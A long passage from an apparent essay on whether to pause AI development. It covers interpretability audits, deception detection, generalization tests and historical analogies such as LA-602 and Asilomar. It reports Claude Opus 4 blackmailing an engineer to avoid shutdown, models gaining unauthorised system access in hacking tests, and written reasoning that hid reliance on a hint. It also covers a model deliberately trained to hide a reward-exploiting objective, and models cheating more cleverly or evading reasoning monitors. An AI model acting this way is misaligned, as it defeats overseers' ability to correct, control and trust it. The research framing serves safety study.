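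3. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the next word. They also recorded how far the replacement differed from the original.
4. They discarded features that had little effect and grouped similar ones by hand, which left a simple diagram.
5. They went back to the original model, suppressed or boosted groups of features, and checked whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

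One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps, and the diagram showed signs of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin", and a direct link also ran from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

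This is mechanistic understanding on a very small scale, because the researchers could predict the effect of a change from their account of the process. Such understanding can also reveal what a model's own explanation leaves out. In another case, a person had hinted at the answer to a calculation. The model's written working looked like an ordinary derivation, but the trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate figure that would fit.

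Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method does not explain attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier words. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* also reports that understanding what the method had found took a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, one person could study fewer than 700 such prompts in a working year.

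### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test a detection method by planting a flaw in a model, because they then know what the method should find. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic gave a model an alignment problem and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

In an experiment published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to have a flaw, in this case a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, a program that scores their outputs. Marks's group trained the language model on invented research about the biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases. It began to exploit others, which suggests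 that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The group also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal this aim when asked.

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represented the invented research. The feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the topic, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the conversational format. One of the supposed biases was towards poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the research feature and related ones cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

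Interpretability can show how a bad aim influences behaviour. It is less clear whether an auditor would find an aim that nobody had planted, because the teams in the exercise knew that something was wrong with the model, and Lindsey and colleagues knew what the problem was.

An auditor of a real model may find nothing. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their methods found no problem, this would be only "a very modest update" against the idea that the model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous aim, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. The chance that remains after a clean result depends on how many dangerous models the audit would catch:

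| Share of dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

In the earlier example based on Rudner's argument, a developer considered releasing a dangerous system 999 times as bad as holding back a safe one, so the chance of danger had to be below 0.1% to justify release. Even an audit that caught 99% of dangerous models would fall just short of meeting that threshold.

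### Nanda's critique and the replies

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founding figure of interpretability research, used to believe it was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning is that a deceptive AI could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he changed his mind.

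Nanda agrees that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, have serious flaws, but he thinks interpretability's flaws are just as fundamental. Superposition and errors in the tools rule out very confident conclusions even if a model cannot disguise its internal processes. Proving that something is absent is especially hard, because researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts either approach can achieve this for superintelligence without a breakthrough.

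Nanda would still use interpretability as one imperfect defence among several, because it may catch problems that other methods miss. How much it adds depends on whether the methods miss the same problems. If two audits each catch 90% of dangerous models, together they miss 1% if their failures are independent (the last row of the table), but 10% if they both miss the same models.

One commenter on Nanda's post said that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Nanda answered that many parts that make sense individually might still combine in unexpected ways, and that he mainly doubted anyone could understand that much of a model. Another commenter said that existing explanations covered only about 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that they addressed.

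Others pointed out that black-box methods may work better in experiments than in practice. Companies put far more effort into making their products seem friendly than researchers put into their test models, so a product's answers may reveal less about its internal workings. Nanda agreed in principle, though he thinks some black-box methods could still work on such products.

A third reply was that we need to know only whether deception is increasing or decreasing as models improve. Measuring this trend is easier than proving that there is no deception, but measured deception could also fall because models have become better at hiding it.

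One participant said a deception detector from Apollo Research, an AI evaluation company, was 95–99% accurate. It used linear probes, which look for a particular direction in the network's activity. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. Even 99% accuracy can be too low for monitoring everyday use. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, a detector that classifies both deceptive and honest responses correctly 99% of the time will catch 99 deceptive ones but also flag 9,999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be genuine.

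Nanda had doubts about interpretability, and in 2025 he thought monitoring a model's written reasoning was probably a better first choice. His doubts have held up better than that alternative. Lindsey now reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As monitoring written reasoning becomes less effective, interpretability becomes more valuable, even if it is unreliable.

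Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also changed direction, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues. Robert Wiblin, a podcaster who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

### Newer tools

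Some results from 2026 are more hopeful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. Both copies received more reward the closer the reconstruction was to the original. Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, though its output did not mention this.

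AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This matters because a hidden aim might not be obvious from the data. But the tool is trained only to reconstruct accurately, so its descriptions could sound plausible and still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

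Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the bolder claim that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are intelligible. He estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in the public model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles.

Some people at OpenAI greeted this as a historic discovery, while many interpretability researchers were calmer. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz considers the work important but denies that it means researchers will soon solve interpretability. He also warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%, because they measure different things. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques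 work on models whose designs are secret.

Even if the 90% figure is right, knowing what each neuron does is only a first step towards knowing what the neurons do together. If a behaviour depends on twenty neurons and the exceptions are spread at random, the chance that each of the twenty has one main job is only 12%. Researchers also identify a neuron's job from texts they have already tried, so they may not know what it will do in a situation unlike any of those texts.

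### Whether good conduct carries over

If models that behaved well in training reliably behaved well everywhere, developers would have less need to understand the mechanism. Anthropic has studied this with fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in this test.

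Anthropic's experiments on older models suggest that such a perfect score may not mean much. In one, training a model on examples of good behaviour in dilemmas very similar to the test reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%.

The researchers got the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text by using conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. The model also did better on a separate assessment of its conduct. In another experiment, they used stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although neither the stories nor the documents resembled the test.

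These results show that some kinds of training carry over much further than others. They also support the weaker version of premise 2, that test results become weaker evidence as new situations differ more from the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas like those in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

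Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had turned off the models' hacking safeguards for the tests, and an error in another organisation's test environment let them reach the internet. The company blamed its own operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

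Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, and he thinks developers can't yet count on any of the proposed remedies. In experiments in May, Anthropic found methods that worked on a few tests. This doesn't contradict Lindsey and Christiano, who are writing about everything a model might do.

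### What another year of research might achieve

Progress in this research suggests that r is above zero. Amodei points out that a year before his essay, nobody could trace a language model's steps or identify millions of its concepts. Within a year after the essay, Anthropic was auditing a model before release with a tool that put its internal activity into words. Amodei thinks a one- or two-year lead over China could decide whether interpretability is ready in time, provided that the leading countries use some of that lead to work on safety.

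To see what such progress is worth, suppose an audit would catch a share d₀ of dangerous models today and d₁ after a year's research, and that the developer fixes or withholds every model it catches. Then

r = (d₁ − d₀) / (1 − d₀)

If the share of dangerous models that the audit catches rises from 25% to 50%, r is a third. With p at 10% and h at 5%, as before, waiting a year is worthwhile if it does less than 0.17% of the harm of a catastrophe, or about 13 million lives when we count only people now alive. If the share rises only from 25% to 30%, r is about 7% and the limit is under 3 million lives. But a rise from 90% to 95% would make r 50%, because the audit would miss half as many dangerous models. Nobody has measured these shares for real models.

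Pachocki's argument that safety research depends on more capable models applies only partly here. Lindsey and colleagues studied a small model that was already on the market, Anthropic ran its training experiments on older models, and Cammarata used a public model. Much about all of these models remains unexplained, so this work could continue during a pause.

However, some problems appear only with new abilities. Anthropic's earlier alignment training was good enough when people mostly chatted with its models, but not when the models began using tools to carry out tasks. Nanda also thinks any breakthrough may have to come from AI systems that do research but are not yet superintelligent. If he is right, that supports Bostrom's advice to hold off on a pause until a capable system exists.

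### How much understanding is enough

A full account of how a model works would be the best protection, but nobody is close to having one, and requiring one would rule out uses that are plainly safe. Even a full account might not be enough to predict a model's effects, which also depend on what people ask it to do and which tools they connect to it.

Requiring developers to detect bad aims reliably is more realistic. Apollo Research is assessing whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt by its models to subvert their developers' intentions, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Developers need this ability for any model that could cause a catastrophe on its own. But a model with no bad aims could still help a terrorist. A search for hidden aims might also have missed the danger in the hacking incidents, where the models did harm while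 pursuing the narrow tasks they were given.

The most sensible requirement is that developers can predict a model's behaviour well enough for the use at hand. As with Rudner's standard of evidence, "well enough" depends on how bad a mistake would be. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, in one comparison, models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they gave the wrong rate of misconduct.

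That is good enough for a model that gives tax advice, but not for an agent that can break into computers and works for days without supervision. A developer would need to know how often the agent would do serious harm, including in situations unlike any in the tests, and no current method can establish that. The developer could still release the model for tax advice without letting it act unsupervised. This requirement is harder to apply to training a more capable model, because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it.

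## How earlier sciences handled dangers they could not rule out

Like AI developers, earlier scientists ran experiments they couldn't be sure were safe. The physicists who built the atomic bomb, the biologists who first joined genes from different species and the physicists who ran the largest particle colliders all asked whether their work might cause a disaster. They all eventually went ahead, but for very different reasons.

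### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the Earth. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project. Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in an interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

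Teller then studied the problem more carefully with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Their report, LA-602, reasons that a nuclear reaction in air, like a fire in damp wood, spreads only if each newly heated part releases more energy than it loses. Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation when they pass close to nuclei, and this radiation escapes through the transparent air around it. They compared the energy gains and losses at each temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. For example, they assumed a reaction rate about sixteen times what the highest measurements for neutrons striking nitrogen would suggest.

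Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. In a larger hot region, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off more energy.

LA-602, a 1946 report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the air, concludes that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started" (reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). It also recommends more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The government kept the report secret until 1973. It is dated a year after the first bomb test, so the people who approved the test must have relied on earlier calculations.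 The calculations took a few physicists' time and did not delay the bomb. Later bombs, one of them about two thousand times as powerful as the first, did not ignite the air either.

Compton is often said to have set a limit on the acceptable risk. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, since LA-602 contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The figure itself is also uncertain, since the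 journalist John Horgan gives it as one in three million in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Kent thinks Compton probably did say something like this, because he never corrected Buck's account. If so, the figure of three in a million is evidence of how much risk a leader of the project thought acceptable, though not of how likely ignition was. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Compton was thinking of a war against the Nazis, but Germany had surrendered two months before the first test.

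Physicists at Los Alamos later underestimated a different explosion, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. They expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little, but it supplied most of the extra energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The physicists understood the basic physics in both cases, but for Castle Bravo they had left an important reaction out of their model.

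### Joining genes from different species

In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to an experiment. Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack feared that the combined DNA would get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further work with the new molecules. By the summer of 1973, other scientists had made *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic by adding a gene.

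Biologists knew how to join the genes but not what the altered bacteria would do. They knew little about whether laboratory strains could survive outdoors, and even less about whether added DNA would help them do so. They had no equivalent of the energy comparison in LA-602, which could show that a chain reaction would die out at any temperature.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that their fears concerned "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Berg wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that every laboratory observed the moratorium.

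It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The summary by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, describes four levels:

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
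|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces droplets |
| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly elsewhere |
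| High | Work that could create a severely harmful organism | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested bacteria |

The scientists postponed experiments they considered too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs. They expected to revise the levels of protection as they learned more, and wanted the strictest levels at the beginning.

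The meeting's best idea was to use bacteria that could hardly live outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that one grade required strains so weak that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. If someone spilled a billion, about ten would survive. In the break-even condition, r was well above zero because the scientists had found a way to make the work safer before resuming it.

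These precautions had modest but real drawbacks. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale had warned at an earlier meeting in 1973 that safety measures would take money and time from cancer research, and that "it behooves us to accept some risk". The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee that oversaw the guidelines, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the guidelines set research back by two or three years at most. Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, spent at least half his working hours on the subject between 1976 and 1978. He writes that the rules agreed at Asilomar also hindered the experiments that could have measured the risks.

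Walters thinks the main problem was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for loosening the rules, so proposals to loosen them could look like violations. By 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, complained that the committee was moving too slowly. NIH had lifted most of the restrictions by about 1982. Berg reports that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and have learned that genes also move between species in nature.

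Several historians wrote about Asilomar for its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules in the Boston area helped the biotechnology industry establish itself there and did not hold research back. The area's universities would probably have attracted companies anyway, but Scheffler's history is at least evidence that regulation did not drive them away. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* shows that Europeans were worried too. Berg had discussed the hazards until midnight with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and a European committee later worked on its own guidelines.

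Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, discuss the Asilomar conference alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. Asilomar did not deal with deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme that included genetic engineering. The moratorium therefore shows that scientists who publish their work openly can hold back together, but not that governments with secret laboratories will do so.

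### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks. He considered a disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the subject, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Some people feared that a strangelet would convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Others worried about black holes, or about a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything as it spread at the speed of light.

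Wilczek helped Jaffe, Busza and colleagues write the safety review *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, first published in 1999. A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough and had a negative charge, and the collider could make them. Jaffe and colleagues give reasons to doubt each condition, and argue that a disaster would require several well-supported theories to be wrong at the same time.

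Physicists assessing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) also drew on a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years. Iron nuclei alone have collided there about 10²⁸ times at energies comparable to those of an earlier accelerator, whereas RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist.

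The comparison with cosmic rays hitting the Moon is not exact, because gold nuclei are heavier than iron and RHIC's collisions are more energetic. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would also be moving fast and might break up before it did any harm, while one made in a head-on collision could be almost at rest. Under certain assumptions about strangelets, RHIC could therefore be dangerous even though the Moon has survived. Jaffe and colleagues reply that these assumptions are contrived and would not make a disaster any more likely.

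Kent criticized how physicists described the results. Another group had calculated that the risk from ten years of RHIC was below one in fifty million, and called this safe. With six billion people alive, that limit allows for an expected loss of up to 120 lives. Kent doubts that any government would have approved a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the review by Jaffe's group described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group dropped the phrase after Kent objected, but he believes that the government had approved RHIC based partly on the original version.

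These figures were upper limits, and the real risk might well have been zero. Kent objected to treating such a limit as sufficient reassurance by itself. He also compared such limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which allow about a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing a handful of people. He calculated that a consistent limit on the risk of killing everyone would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which is three billion times stricter than the limit Buck attributed to Compton.

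Similar fears arose over the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions on the Earth equivalent to 100,000 LHC programmes. The main worry this time was microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate at once, but nobody has observed this. If they did not, slow ones made at the LHC might stay inside the Earth, while fast ones made by cosmic rays might pass straight through.

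Ellis and colleagues relied on a three-part argument from a study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. The first part is that black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have stopped many of those made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If they are stable and uncharged, dense stars such as white dwarfs would have trapped them, yet we still see old white dwarfs.

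These reviews took only some physicists' time and did not delay either collider. The LHC started in 2008, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. Neither machine has done any of the harm people feared.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Physicists sometimes gave extremely low figures for these risks. Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why we should not take such figures at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is flawed. Then

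P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

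A one in a thousand chance that a scientific paper has a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. An important paper on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

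In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, anyone considering the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

The method's weak point is P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If we put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in the example falls to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what the value should be. A flawed safety argument does not make a project dangerous, and the flaw in the RHIC argument turned out to be harmless. But when a project could kill everyone, we need a positive reason for choosing a very low value.

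Some readers objected that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can fully prove that it is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that nothing suggests how a falling pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous in that respect than holding on to it. Colliders were different because physicists had described specific ways they might cause a disaster.

If the one in a million figure was right for the LHC, the break-even condition would have favoured some delay. With 6.5 billion people alive, the expected loss was 6,500 lives, so a year of checking that halved the risk would have been worthwhile unless the delay caused more than 3,250 deaths. Postponing a physics experiment is unlikely to do that much harm.

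Independent arguments reduce the risk of error much more than a more exact version of one argument does. If each of the three layers in the black hole study had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million cases. But a mistake in basic physics could undermine several layers together. If one layer's failure raised each of the others' chance of failing to 10%, all three would fail once in 10,000 cases.

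### What carries over to AI

The bomb and collider physicists could put an upper limit on the danger. For the bomb, they compared energy gains and losses at every temperature. For colliders, they had evidence from cosmic rays, which had caused similar collisions for billions of years. AI developers have neither kind of evidence. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization. There is also no natural record of advanced AI to examine.

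The figures for AI risk are also much higher. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The illustrative 0.5% for a single model in the break-even example is 5,000 times one in a million. At such levels, doubt about an estimate can lower it as well as raise it. Suppose someone estimates a 5% risk but has a 50% chance of being badly mistaken. If the risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk falls to 3%. If it is 10%, the overall risk rises to 7.5%.

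The formula is more useful for checking a developer's claim that its model is very safe. If the developer puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in a thousand. An AI safety argument that relies on tests and monitoring is surely more likely to be flawed than one based on well-established physics.

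Recombinant DNA is therefore the closest of these cases to AI, because the biologists couldn't calculate the danger either and chose precautions to match a rough estimate of it. Capability thresholds work similarly. But containment is harder for AI. A weakened bacterium dies outside the laboratory, while a stolen model runs just as well on a thief's computers, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident got out by themselves. Berg and colleagues also insisted that scientists rigorously test weakened bacteria before relying on them, and no one can yet test an AI model's restraint to a comparable standard.

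The biologists also found it easier to pause. Most of them relied on public funds, often from one agency, and their work had not yet made anyone rich. That soon changed, and Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg doubted that a conference like Asilomar could settle a dispute in which people have strong economic interests. CERN was the sole owner of the LHC and had no close competitor, so it could have waited without losing a race. AI has several leading developers in at least two rival countries, all with a great deal of money at stake. Their proposals to slow down appear in "What AI companies did and proposed when they could not rule out danger".

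Like the 1974 letter, an AI moratorium could still postpone only specific experiments. Such a pause disrupts less research and is easier to accept than a general halt, provided people can tell in advance which experiments are dangerous. Biologists could usually tell from the genes they planned to use, but AI developers often have no similar guide.

### Cases that ended badly

Bomb tests, gene splicing and colliders are famous partly because the disasters people feared never happened. Their safe outcomes are weak evidence that scientists judge such risks well. If each had carried a 20% chance of disaster, all three would still have ended well about half the time. For extinction risks, the record provides no evidence, because no one would survive a failure to record it.

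We can learn more from smaller disasters because people survive to study them. Walters contrasts the biologists' openness with officials' reassurances about the blood supply in the early years of AIDS, and about British beef as evidence grew that people could catch mad cow disease from cattle. In 1986 engineers warned NASA's managers against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, but could not give them a precise probability. The managers went ahead, and all seven astronauts died. The officials and managers had warnings but treated the lack of proof as a reason to carry on.

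Choosing cases in which scientists discussed the danger beforehand also leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. Engineers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. Only in 1974 did two chemists show that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments still had time to phase them out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

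## What AI companies did and proposed when they could not rule out danger

AI companies see their own test results months before anyone else, so what they do in response is evidence of how dangerous their staff think the models are. But they also make money from those models, so a company that warns of danger may be sincere, or it may want to advertise a powerful product or encourage rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. Actions that require time or money are better evidence than warnings, because a company that did not believe in the danger would have less reason to take them.

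Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. He later pledged to give away his stake in the company, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. His resignation and pledge make his warning more credible. But the most worried employees are also the most likely to leave, so his views may not be typical of those who stayed.

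### How a capability threshold works

Companies set capability thresholds, then test whether new models cross them. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody can test this directly without making a weapon, so testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems. The results often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold.

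A company can wait to add safeguards until it has shown that a model is dangerous, or it can add them whenever it cannot rule out danger. Suppose its testers put the chance of danger at 40%. The company will release the model without safeguards if it requires 90% confidence in danger before adding them, but it will add them if it requires 90% confidence in safety before leaving them off. By the algebra used earlier for Rudner's argument, requiring 90% confidence in safety makes sense if leaving a dangerous model unprotected is nine times as bad as protecting a safe one. Requiring 90% confidence in danger makes sense only if needless protection is nine times as bad as a missing safeguard, which is hard to believe when the danger is a biological weapon.

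Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it was sure the model needed. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the substitute tasks, and that it could no longer rule the danger out. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy allowed this precaution, and that the company might remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary. The safeguards included filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

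OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. The company treated the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm.

These precautions were a fairly small burden because they blocked only a narrow range of requests. They also gave the companies practice, as the staged release of GPT-2 had given OpenAI. Anthropic had been running such safeguards for about a year when it judged in 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone make a known weapon. The decisions of 2025 show that companies will treat doubt about danger as a reason to adopt precautions that burden them little. They don't show whether companies would stop if that were the only adequate precaution, and Anthropic has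 changed its position on whether it would.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each level of danger to a set of safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise.

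Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's main argument, which is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe because, if others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

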